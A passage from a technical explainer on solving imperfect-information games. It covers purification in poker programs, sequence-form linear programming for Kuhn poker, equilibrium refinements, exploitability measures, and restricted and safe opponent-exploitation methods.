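Suppose the abstraction leaves out Right. In its equilibrium, player 1 chooses Up a third of the time and Down two thirds. In the real game, player 2 always chooses Right, and this mix loses an average of four points. With purification, player 1 always chooses Down and loses only one. Different payoffs can make purification the worse choice, and Ganzfried and colleagues point out that neither method is better in every game.

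Purification does harm in Kuhn poker. In the exact solution, player 2 bluffs with a third of the jacks and calls with a third of the queens. Purification would reduce both fractions to zero. Player 1 could then bluff with every jack, and player 2 would lose 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of winning 1/18. As with determinization, a test against an equilibrium opponent would not reveal the problem, because player 2 would still win 1/18.

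This weakens some of the evidence for purification. Ganzfried and colleagues tested 24 strategies against a fixed equilibrium opponent in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Purification improved 19 of them. They also entered two programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition that differed only in how they rounded their probabilities. The purified program won its division and beat the one that used thresholding. But of the 17 programs in the competition whose makers described how they worked, only two tried to exploit their opponents, so being predictable carried little risk.

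A stricter test is how much a program would lose to the best possible opponent. Ganzfried and colleagues measured this for two programs that play Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The losses are in thousandths of a big blind, a standard opening bet, per hand:

| Rounding | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Drop actions below 15% | 318 | 259 |
| Purification | 350 | 437 |

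Some rounding made GS6 harder to exploit, but any rounding made Hyperborean easier to exploit. The researchers suggest that Hyperborean's strategy came from a more detailed abstraction, so its probabilities contained fewer errors for rounding to remove. For similar reasons, Claudico's designers used higher cutoffs in later betting rounds, where their calculations were less precise. But Ganzfried wrote in 2015 that little theory explained why rounding worked so consistently.

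Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, purifies its strategy only partly. If the search finds the strategy safe, meaning that the strategy guarantees a result at least as good as the one expected before the turn, Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves. Otherwise it plays the most probable move. Because probabilities can fluctuate during the search, it includes an alternative to that move only if the alternative's probability stayed above zero throughout the second half of the thinking time. Obscuro adds the probability of every excluded move to that of the most probable move.

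In a 1,000-game match at five seconds a move, Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version that could mix any number of these stable moves, even when the strategy did not seem safe. It won 662 games, drew 79 and lost 259. Limiting randomness clearly made the program stronger in this game, probably because many of the extra moves were bad, and one bad move in chess can lose a piece or the king. But the match does not measure how exploitable the limit makes Obscuro, because neither version tries to learn its opponent's habits.

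The limit still leaves some variety because it applies to each search separately, and searches stop at slightly different points and produce different probabilities. Over 10,000 games, Obscuro opened with at least six different moves as White, although it chose one of two pawn moves 96% of the time.

Training a program through self-play involves a similar choice. Sokota and colleagues gradually reduced the pressure on their Stratego program, Ataraxos, to play randomly. Its play remained underdeveloped when they reduced the pressure too slowly. If they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost most of its variety, it had trouble learning more, and it often became easy to exploit.

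## Sequential and finite play: memory, plans and linear programming

When players move in sequence, their actions reveal information. In Kuhn poker, if player 2 holds the queen, player 1 is at first equally likely to have the jack or the king. At equilibrium, player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack, so after a bet the king is three times as likely as the jack.

Sequential play also multiplies the number of pure strategies, or complete plans, because it gives players more information sets. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has six information sets, two for each of the three cards: one for the opening move and one for responding to a bet after checking. Each offers two actions, so Player 1 has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

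Simultaneous-move games are the special case in which each player has a single information set, so a plan is just an action. A table with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's describes the whole game. A sequential game can also be written as a table, called the normal form, with a row or column for each complete plan. But a player who can tell apart 100 situations, with two actions in each, has 2¹⁰⁰ plans.

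### Information sets that cross branches

In chess, a program can avoid listing plans by working backwards from the end of the game, one branch at a time. The last decision in Kuhn poker shows why this fails with hidden information. Player 1 has checked the queen, player 2 has bet, and player 1 must call or fold. The information set contains two histories, one in which player 2 has the jack and one in which player 2 has the king, on branches that separated at the deal. Calling is right against the jack and wrong against the king, but player 1 can't tell which card player 2 has, so player 1 has to do the same on both branches.

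Player 1's better choice depends on how often player 2 bets each card. That decision comes earlier in the tree, so a program working backwards has not reached it. How often player 2 should bet depends in turn on how often player 1 will call, so neither decision can be solved first. Koller and Pfeffer (1995), in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, point out that even the idea of a subtree is unclear in such games. A program cannot determine which point in the tree it has reached, and the opponent's information sets may extend beyond any part it tries to separate out.

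### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player picks a whole plan at random before the game and follows it to the end. With a behaviour strategy, the player picks an action at random at each information set, as in the solution of Kuhn poker. In that game, a mixed strategy for player 1 involves 64 probabilities, while a behaviour strategy involves only six.

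Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using behaviour strategies. For every mixed strategy, there is a behaviour strategy that gives each terminal history the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the opponents do.

Finding the behaviour strategy that matches a mixed strategy takes one division per action. Suppose player 1's mixed strategy gives a total probability of 1/2 to plans that bet the queen, 1/4 to plans that check it and then fold, and 1/4 to plans that check it and then call. Plans that check have a total probability of 1/2, and plans that check and then call make up half of that. The matching behaviour strategy therefore checks the queen half the time and, if player 2 then bets, calls half the time.

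This works because perfect recall, as Farina defines it, requires all the histories in an information set to contain the same sequence of the player's own earlier actions. The same plans are then compatible with every history in the set, and only chance and the opponent determine which history has occurred.

Mixed and behaviour strategies are not equivalent when a player forgets earlier choices. Suppose a player secretly chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then has to choose again. The player wins if the two choices match and an opponent fails to guess them. A mixed strategy that picks "left both times" or "right both times" with equal probability wins half the time. A behaviour strategy can't coordinate the two choices, so it can guarantee winning at most a quarter of the time.

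The absent-minded driver, a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, fails in the other direction. A driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember at the second whether there was a first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver has only one information set, and so only two plans: always exit, worth 0, or always continue, worth 1. No mixture of the two is worth more than 1. But a driver who continues with probability *p* at each exit earns an average of

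4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which reaches 4/3 when *p* = 2/3. Kuhn's own definition of a game excluded this case, because it allowed each play of the game to pass through an information set only once.

### From plans to sequences

Behaviour strategies need few numbers, but they make payoffs awkward to optimise. Farina's *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (2023) illustrates this with Kuhn poker. Suppose player 1 checks a certain card with probability 0.1 and calls a bet with probability 0.8, and player 2 bets with probability 0.4. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the history with this check, bet and call has probability 1/6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8. When player 1's two probabilities are both unknown, the payoff contains their product, so it is no longer a linear function of player 1's strategy and the standard methods for linear problems do not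 apply.

The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel brought to AI in 1994, treats the product 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 as a single unknown. A sequence lists one player's actions along a path through the tree, leaving out moves by chance and the other player. Its weight is the product of the probabilities of those actions. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has four sequences for each of the three cards: bet; check; check, then fold; and check, then call. Adding the empty sequence, for the point before player 1 acts, gives 13.

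Koller and Pfeffer generalised the game to larger decks, in which the highest card still wins. The saving then becomes enormous:

| Cards in the deck | Player 1's whole plans | Plans without unreachable choices | Player 1's sequences | Histories in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 13 | 55 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6,561 | 33 | 505 |
| 52 | 2 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 209 | 23,869 |

The third column leaves out choices that a plan's own earlier actions make irrelevant, such as whether to call with a card that the plan always bets. This reduces the number of plans, but the number still grows exponentially.

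Von Stengel (2024) explains in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* that turning weights back into probabilities takes another division. If "check the queen" has weight 1 and "check the queen, then call" has weight 1/2, dividing the second weight by the first gives a probability of 1/2 that player 1 calls after checking the queen. The division makes sense only with perfect recall, since otherwise different sequences could lead to the same information set.

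### The linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, it has a weight *x* for each non-empty sequence and a value *v* for each of player 2's six information sets:

```
maximise     v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 + v6

subject to   x(check) + x(bet) = 1                        for each card
             x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)   for each card
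             x >= 0                                       for each sequence
             v <= player 1's payoff if player 2 takes     for each action at
                  that action                             each information set
```

The first constraint makes player 1 either check or bet. The second divides the whole weight of checking between folding and calling. The third rules out negative probabilities. Together they describe exactly the strategies available to player 1.

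The last constraint represents an opponent who responds as well as possible. Each *v* is the amount that one of player 2's information sets contributes to player 1's average payoff. Player 2 will choose the action that is worst for player 1, so *v* cannot exceed the payoff from either action. When player 2 has the queen and faces a bet, for example, the two limits are

- *v* ≤ [*x*(bet jack) + *x*(bet king)] / 6, if player 2 folds;
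- *v* ≤ [2*x*(bet king) − 2*x*(bet jack)] / 6, if player 2 calls.

The limits are equal when player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack, the ratio that the indifference equations gave.

In one solution, player 1 bets with a sixth of the jacks and half the kings, and calls with half the queens. The table below gives player 1's payoffs in thirty-sixths of a chip.

| Player 2's situation | Player 2 checks or folds | Player 2 bets or calls | *v* |
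|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Queen, after a check | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| King, after a check | −11 | −14 | −14 |
| Jack, after a bet | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Queen, after a bet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| King, after a bet | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The last column adds up to −2/36, or −1/18, which is the value of the game. Player 2's two options tie in only two rows, and those are the situations where player 2 has to randomise.

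Farina's general program maximises *f*₂ᵀ*v* subject to *F*₁*x* = *f*₁, *F*₂ᵀ*v* ≤ *A*ᵀ*x* and *x* ≥ 0. The matrix *A* holds the payoffs for each pair of sequences, multiplied by the probabilities of the chance moves. *F*₁ and *f*₁ define the constraints on player 1's weights, and *F*₂ and *f*₂ define the same constraints for player 2. In games where player 2 moves more than once, the limit on each *v* also includes the values of the information sets that can follow.

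Linear programming duality turns the condition that player 2 responds as well as possible into a list of upper limits. With *x* fixed, player 2's best response solves a linear program that minimises player 1's expected payoff. Duality replaces this minimisation with a maximisation that has the same value. That maximisation and player 1's maximisation over *x* then combine into a single linear program. This requires zero-sum scoring, because player 2's best response must also be the worst one for player 1. A matching program gives player 2's strategy and has the same value.

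Koller and Pfeffer built the method into Gala, a system that turns a description of a game's rules into a tree and solves it. In the solution to their eight-card poker game, player 1 bluffs fairly often with the lowest card and less often with the next lowest, never bets the middle cards, and bets more often with the high ones.

### What solving a game costs

The linear program for a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall grows in proportion to the game tree. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size, so they can solve these games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Von Stengel credits the linear-size program to a 1961 result by I. V. Romanovskii and to his own 1996 work.

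In Koller and Pfeffer's tests, the linear programs for the largest poker trees, with more than 20,000 points, each took less than ten seconds to solve. Generating the programs took most of the time. The normal form became unusable for trees a fraction of that size.

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard without perfect recall, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time. A poker program that ignores some of the earlier cards has fewer situations to deal with, but it loses the polynomial-time guarantee that comes with perfect recall. The loss may be gradual. In *Strategies for Extensive Form Games*, Stearns extends the linear description of strategies to players who forget, and finds that it stays small if their recall is close enough to perfect.

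Randomising also makes the best strategy easier to compute, because probabilities can vary smoothly. Without it, a player must choose among a huge number of all-or-nothing combinations, and finding the best one is NP-hard in games with chance moves, even for players who remember everything.

Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that from Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method until 2026, mathematicians knew only a weakly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data, as well as with the number of variables and constraints. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of steps does not grow with the number of digits.

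For games, this means the number of arithmetic steps needed to find an equilibrium is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the game tree alone. Changing the bet in Kuhn poker from 1 chip to 1.000001 no longer raises that bound, although each step may involve longer numbers. This should make little practical difference to poker, where payoffs are mostly small whole numbers.

OpenAI's other result that day concerns the simplex method, which Koller and Pfeffer describe as working well in practice. The textbook version moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional solid. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path always connects two corners, so the textbook version cannot run in polynomial time on every problem. But Huiberts says the smallest counterexample has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and notes that practical versions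 of simplex do not stay strictly on the corners.

The size of the tree remains the main obstacle. Perfect recall requires a separate information set for every past that a player might remember, so the tree usually grows exponentially with the length of the game. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) studies phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks, and Dark Hex on a nine-cell board. Both games have millions of information sets. In Stratego, each of the more than 10³³ possible setups would need its own weight before anyone has moved.

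In 1995 Koller and Pfeffer expected soon to solve trees with hundreds of thousands of points, but thought full poker was probably out of reach. They noticed that solutions often treated similar hands alike, and suggested grouping such hands and solving the smaller game that results. This is the idea behind abstraction. Later programs combined abstraction with iterative solvers, which approach an equilibrium step by step without writing out the linear program.

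### Why the game has to end

A linear program needs a finite list of sequences, so the game must have finitely many actions and a limit on its length. Even no-limit poker meets both conditions. Players bet whole chips, cannot bet more than they have, and must raise by at least a minimum amount, so the betting has to stop.

Board games rely on draw rules to keep play finite. Under the international rules of chess, a game is drawn once each side has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. There can be at most 30 captures and 96 pawn moves, so no game can last 10,000 moves a side. Stratego's rules restrict moving back and forth and endless chasing, and computer versions typically also limit the number of moves without an attack. Rudolph and colleagues include a final time step in their definition of a game.

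Without such limits, even a simple zero-sum game may have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each write down a whole number, and the higher number wins. Whatever probabilities player 1 uses, player 2 can pick a number high enough to win 99% of the time, so player 2 always has a better reply. Nash's theorem does not apply because each player has infinitely many actions.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, nothing is hidden from the players, and play moves between a fixed set of positions partly by chance, possibly forever. The players can choose each move based only on the current position, however long the game has lasted.

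Hidden information makes problems with no time limit much harder, even with only one player. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that some of these planning problems are undecidable. When the planner cannot see the true state of the world and has no deadline, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. With a deadline, a program could in principle check every plan.

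### After an opponent's mistake

An equilibrium strategy may play badly in situations that the opponent should never have allowed. Suppose someone rolls a die under a cup. Without looking, player 1 either ends the game with no payment or offers player 2 $10 for correctly guessing whether the die shows a six. Player 1 should never make the offer, because either guess has some chance of winning.

Player 2 should guess "not six", but "six" is also part of a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 always ends the game, player 2's guess never affects the result, and player 1 would still lose by making the offer even if player 2 would guess "six". A linear programming solver could return either strategy, since both have zero exploitability. But if player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "six" wins an average of $1.67, compared with $8.33 for "not six".

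Player 2's information set spans six branches, one for each face of the die, so no smaller part of the tree forms a game of its own. The usual remedy in games such as chess, which is to require equilibrium play in every part that does form its own game, therefore does not help here.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, assumes that players occasionally make mistakes. It alters the game so that players must take every action at every information set with at least some tiny probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of the altered games' equilibria as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the altered games, Player 1 sometimes makes the offer by accident, so "not six" is the only good answer.

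But Selten's players also worry about their own future mistakes, so they may avoid a winning line because it requires several accurate moves later on. Jean-François Mertens found a two-player game in which this worry leads some player to use a weakly dominated strategy in every trembling-hand equilibrium of the game tree, meaning that another strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme proposed in 1984, removes this problem by having players allow for their opponents' past and future mistakes but assume that they will make none themselves from now on.

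Quasi-perfection is also easy to express in the sequence form. The program replaces the constraint *x* ≥ 0 with a requirement that each sequence of *k* actions have a weight of at least *ε*ᵏ, where *ε* is positive. If *ε* is small enough, the solution specifies how to play at every information set, including those that an ordinary equilibrium never reaches.

Both refinements treat all mistakes as vanishingly rare, but weak players make some mistakes often. Neither refinement identifies which mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make. To exploit these mistakes, a program needs a model of the opponent, and it may have to deviate from equilibrium play to use that model.

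## Constant-sum scoring between two players

In a two-player constant-sum game, a program can play well without a model of its opponent. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, so an opponent who maximizes their own score also minimizes the program's. A strategy that does well against that opponent will do at least as well against any other.

Subtracting half the total from each player's payoff makes any two-player constant-sum game zero-sum, as it does with chess scores, without changing its best responses or equilibria. Player 1's average payoff, *u*, then describes the result for both players, since player 2's is −*u*.

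### The minimax theorem

Suppose that in matching pennies two heads cost player 1 two dollars, while every other result is still worth one dollar. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | −2 | +1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | +1 | −1 |

If player 1 had to announce a choice first, the better choice would be tails, which loses one dollar. If player 2 had to announce first, player 1 would win one dollar, so player 1 does two dollars better by going second.

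The players can instead announce probabilities. If player 1 shows heads with probability *p*, player 1 averages −2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p* against heads and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 against tails. Player 2 hears the announcement and picks the side that gives player 1 the lower average. Player 1 does best by making the two averages equal, which gives *p* = 2/5 and an average of −1/5. By the same calculation, player 2 can announce heads with probability 2/5 and hold player 1 to −1/5, so neither player gains by going second.

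Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of every finite two-player zero-sum game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, state the theorem in the usual form. If *s* stands for player 1's strategy and *t* for player 2's, then

max*ₛ* min*ₜ* *u*(*s*, *t*) = min*ₜ* max*ₛ* *u*(*s*, *t*).

The left side is the most player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the least player 2 can hold player 1 to. Both sides equal *v*, the value of the game, which is −1/5 in this version of matching pennies and −1/18 in Kuhn poker. In a sequential game, *s* and *t* cover the whole tree, and the two linear programs described above, one for each player, compute the two sides.

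### One value, interchangeable strategies and a guarantee

Suppose (*s*, *t*) is an equilibrium. Since *t* is a best response to *s*, and player 2 gains only what player 1 loses, no strategy for player 2 can push player 1 below *u*(*s*, *t*) while player 1 uses *s*. In the same way, no strategy for player 1 can earn more than *u*(*s*, *t*) against *t*. The same holds for any other equilibrium (*s*′, *t*′), so

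*u*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *u*(*s*, *t*′) ≤ *u*(*s*′, *t*′) ≤ *u*(*s*′, *t*) ≤ *u*(*s*, *t*).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Every equilibrium therefore gives player 1 the same average, *v*. The strategies are also interchangeable. Because *s* guarantees player 1 at least *v* and *t*′ limits player 1 to at most *v*, (*s*, *t*′) is an equilibrium too. In Kuhn poker, player 1 can choose any solution, from never bluffing to bluffing with a jack a third of the time, without knowing which one player 2 has in mind.

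*s* earns at least *v* against any opponent, even one who knows *s* completely. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this "perfect defence". The derivation assumes that player 2's best response is the worst one for player 1, so it fails with other kinds of scoring or with a third player.

Because of these properties, a program can train without data about its opponents. Computing *s* requires only the rules of the game, and *s* will work even if the opponent has computed a different equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues point out that maximising the average score directly would instead require knowing which opponents the program will meet and how often. That may be impractical to find out, or there may be no fixed answer. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that the programs that reached superhuman level in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker were all designed to approximate an equilibrium rather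 than to find their opponents' weaknesses.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium. Researchers measure the shortfall by exploitability, which is how much a worst-case opponent wins against the program on average. Sokota explains in MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* that in poker this opponent would not know a player's hand, but would know how the player behaves with every possible hand.

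For player 1's seat alone, the exploitability of *s* is *v* − min*ₜ* *u*(*s*, *t*), the amount by which its worst result falls short of the value. A program that plays both seats has a strategy for each, *s* and *t*, and its exploitability is

½ [max*ₜ*′ *u*₂(*s*, *t*′) + max*ₛ*′ *u*₁(*s*′, *t*)],

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two players' payoffs. This is the average of the two seats' exploitabilities. The value of the game drops out because it is *v* for one player and −*v* for the other.

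Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero in either seat, so the calculation is short. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. One of them throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. With one point for a win, the possible replies earn:

- Rock: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
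- Paper: 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4
- Scissors: 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

The best reply is rock, so the program's exploitability is 0.4 points a throw, or 400 in a match of 1,000 throws. A player who always throws rock has the maximum exploitability, 1,000 points a match. Only a player who throws all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

Alternating seats matters because many games favour one of them. Rudolph and colleagues calculate that three-by-three Dark Hex is worth 1 to the player who moves first, so a perfect first player always wins. Phantom tic-tac-toe is worth 0.67 to the first player. Without alternation, the result of a match in either game would depend mostly on who moved first.

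In Kuhn poker, a player 1 who bets every king but never bluffs loses up to 1/9 of a chip per hand on average. Player 1 would lose 1/18 even if both players followed an equilibrium, so the player's exploitability in that seat is the remaining 1/18. If the same player follows an equilibrium strategy in the other seat, the exploitability averaged over both seats is 1/36.

### The player who always throws rock

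Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win far less than a strategy that exploits a weak opponent. Always throwing paper wins every throw against someone who always throws rock, while the equilibrium strategy of random play only breaks even on average. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay by a programmer of Rock Paper Scissors bots, criticizes random play for doing no better against the worst opponents than against the best.

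In Lanctot and colleagues' matches, random play averaged zero against the 43 programs. The best program, Greenberg, averaged 288 points per 1,000 throws. It extends an earlier winner, Iocaine Powder, which predicts the opponent's next throw in several ways, such as counting past throws or looking for repeated patterns. Iocaine Powder then derives six strategies from each prediction, including some for opponents who are trying to predict its throws, and uses whichever has worked best so far.

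None of the other programs won more than about four points a match from Greenberg. That does not prove Greenberg is safe from larger losses, because none of them was designed to beat it. The researchers also trained learning programs against each competitor separately. On average, a program's worst loss against the original field was only about three quarters of its worst loss once these learning programs were included.

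The same problem appears in poker. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) measured the exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, which is how much each would lose on average to an opponent playing the best response to it. A player who always folded would lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The safest program they measured would lose 135, while PULPO, which was designed to take more risk to beat weak opponents, would lose 399. PULPO still won the event that rewarded total winnings.

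### Why equilibrium play still wins

Rock-paper-scissors makes equilibrium play look worse than it usually is. Rock, paper and scissors all earn zero on average against the equilibrium strategy, so a player using it gains no advantage whichever one the opponent chooses. Brown and Sandholm observe that in more complex games even tying with an equilibrium player can be difficult, because many actions lose against equilibrium play.

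Kuhn poker has both kinds of mistake. Suppose player 1 follows the equilibrium in which they bet every king, and player 2 mistakenly calls every bet with the jack. In a sixth of hands, player 2 has the jack and player 1 has the king, and player 2 now loses two chips instead of one. This raises player 1's average by 1/6 of a chip per hand, from −1/18 to +1/9, and player 1 doesn't have to study the opponent to get it. If player 2 instead bluffs with every jack after a check, player 1's average stays at −1/18. The equilibrium also has player 2 bluff with the jack, but less often. To profit from the extra bluffs, player 1 has to notice them and start calling more.

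Large games offer many chances to choose an action that loses outright. Rudolph and colleagues write that low exploitability tends to mean reliable wins in such games. In their experiments on five games, the training methods with the lowest exploitability also matched or beat the others head to head.

But exploitability does not determine how strong programs rank against each other. Of the programs from the 2010 competition that Johanson and colleagues measured, the top-ranked one was exploitable for 300, yet it roughly tied with two that were exploitable for only 135 and 141. The researchers think an opponent would be unlikely to win the full amount without knowing the program's whole strategy in advance.

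A strategy that wins reliably may not win as much as possible. *AlphaExploitem* reports that against a set of weak players in Leduc hold'em, a program trained by self-play won about half a big blind per hand, while one that also used its opponent's earlier hands won about one. The second program did no worse against equilibrium opponents. However, the researchers assumed that weak players do not adapt, and the handcrafted opponents never changed their strategies, so the result does not show how the program would fare against someone who pretended to be weak and then switched.

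### Responding to an imperfect model

A player can win more by modeling the opponent and playing a best response to that model, but this fails badly if the model is wrong. In the essay on rock-paper-scissors, the writer had read that people tend to open with rock, and so played paper against a friend. The friend had seen the same statistics, played scissors and won.

A restricted Nash response allows for such errors. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as possible. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as solving a larger game that starts with a chance move to one of two copies of the original game. The opponent must follow the model in one copy and can play freely in the other. Only the opponent learns which copy the players are in. An equilibrium of this larger game gives the response, which is an ordinary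 equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1.

Suppose the model predicts that the opponent always throws rock. Solving the larger game gives:

| Probability *p* that the model is right | Response | Wins per throw against rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each throw equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
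| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle response wins two thirds of the available points at a third of the risk. It never plays scissors, which loses to rock, but it sometimes plays rock in case the opponent switches to scissors.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced the method in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007) and proved that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability does better against the model. Let *ε* be the response's exploitability. A free opponent holds the response to *v* − *ε*. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most *ε* earns at least that much in the free copy. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better than the response in the larger game, which is impossible because the response is already a best response there.

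The method also limits how exploitable the response can be. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least *v* in the larger game, so the response must do so too. If the response gains *g* over the value against the model, then *pg* − (1 − *p*)*ε* ≥ 0, so its exploitability *ε* is at most *pg*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 1/2, the exploitability is at most the gain, and in practice it is often much smaller. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested a version for Leduc that looks only a limited distance ahead, and at *p* = 1/2 its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. However, looking less far ahead weakens the guarantee, and the exploitability could exceed the gain against nearly optimal opponents.

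Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested restricted responses in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The opponents included A60 and A80, two failed attempts at exploitative programs. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, with the average taken over eight opponents:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against a near-equilibrium program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
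| Approximate best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 41 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted response won a little over a quarter as much against A60 as the best response did, but it avoided the best response's huge losses against other opponents. It had the best average of the three, although most of that came from its winnings against A60. Restricted responses to some of the other opponents averaged less than the near-equilibrium program.

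Building the model takes a lot of data. The researchers typically observed five million hands of each opponent's play, although one million could be enough for a reasonable response. No human plays that many hands against one opponent. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many samples to compete with people. They also pointed out that an opponent can change strategy at any moment.

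### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response carries some risk from the start, whereas the goal of safe exploitation is to earn at least the value of the game over a whole series of rounds. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that no program could exploit opponents without putting that value at risk, but disproved this in 2015. Their solution, as Jeary and Turrini describe it, depends on "gifts", which are mistakes that lose to an equilibrium strategy, such as calling with the jack in Kuhn poker.

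One version of the algorithm keeps a balance that starts at zero. Before each round, the program computes a best response to its model of the opponent. If the exploitability of this response is no greater than the balance, the program uses it. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the round, it calculates its average winnings against the most damaging opponent strategy consistent with the observed play, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the balance. If player 2 calls with a jack in Kuhn poker while player 1 is betting every king, the balance rises by 1/6 of a chip, and player 1 can then risk up to that amount.

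In rock-paper-scissors, a strictly safe program can never exploit an opponent who always throws rock, however long the match. The game has no gifts, because every throw ties with the equilibrium strategy on average. The algorithm also needs an exact equilibrium, which is unavailable in large games, and this version has to see the opponent's private cards after each round. Jeary and Turrini's version works with an approximate equilibrium, but it guarantees only the worst-case result of that approximation, which may be below the value of the game.

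*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead describes a program that lets the user set a limit on exploitability. The program tracks how often the opponent takes each action in broad types of situation. It counts a frequency as a weakness only if it differs from equilibrium by more than ten percentage points after allowing for statistical error. It then computes restricted responses for several values of *p*, measures the exploitability of each, and rejects any that exceed the limit. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the program may miss a profit, but it will lose no more than the limit on average, even to an opponent who knows its strategy.

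In Leduc, a restricted response with *p* = 0.5 earned 46% of a best response's gain against one flawed opponent, with 6% of the best response's exploitability. Against 24 scripted opponents, Li and Huang's full program eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a more cautious rule that waited for strong evidence and then switched completely. A comparison strategy that used the same model but hedged by mixing equilibrium play with a full best response had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's program.

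The check requires computing a best response over the entire game tree, so Li and Huang tested the program only on small games. Gathering evidence also takes time, and in a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, short matches often ended before the program had confirmed any weakness to exploit.

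## Partners, third players and other scoring rules

The guarantees of equilibrium play hold for two players whose payoffs always add up to the same total. With other scoring rules, or with a third player, an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who uses it.

Suppose two friends want to meet at a café but can't contact each other. Player 1 prefers café A and player 2 prefers café B, but both would rather meet at the wrong café than not meet at all. Player 1's payoff comes first:

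| | Player 2 goes to A | Player 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes to B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this coordination game the battle of the sexes. It has three equilibria: both friends go to A, both go to B, or each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time. In the random equilibrium they meet four times in nine and average 2/3 each, less than either would get by always meeting at the other's favourite.

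In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value and their strategies are interchangeable. But here, if player 1 follows the equilibrium at A and player 2 follows the one at B, both get nothing. A program that computes an equilibrium by itself still has to guess which one the other player is following, a problem known as equilibrium selection.

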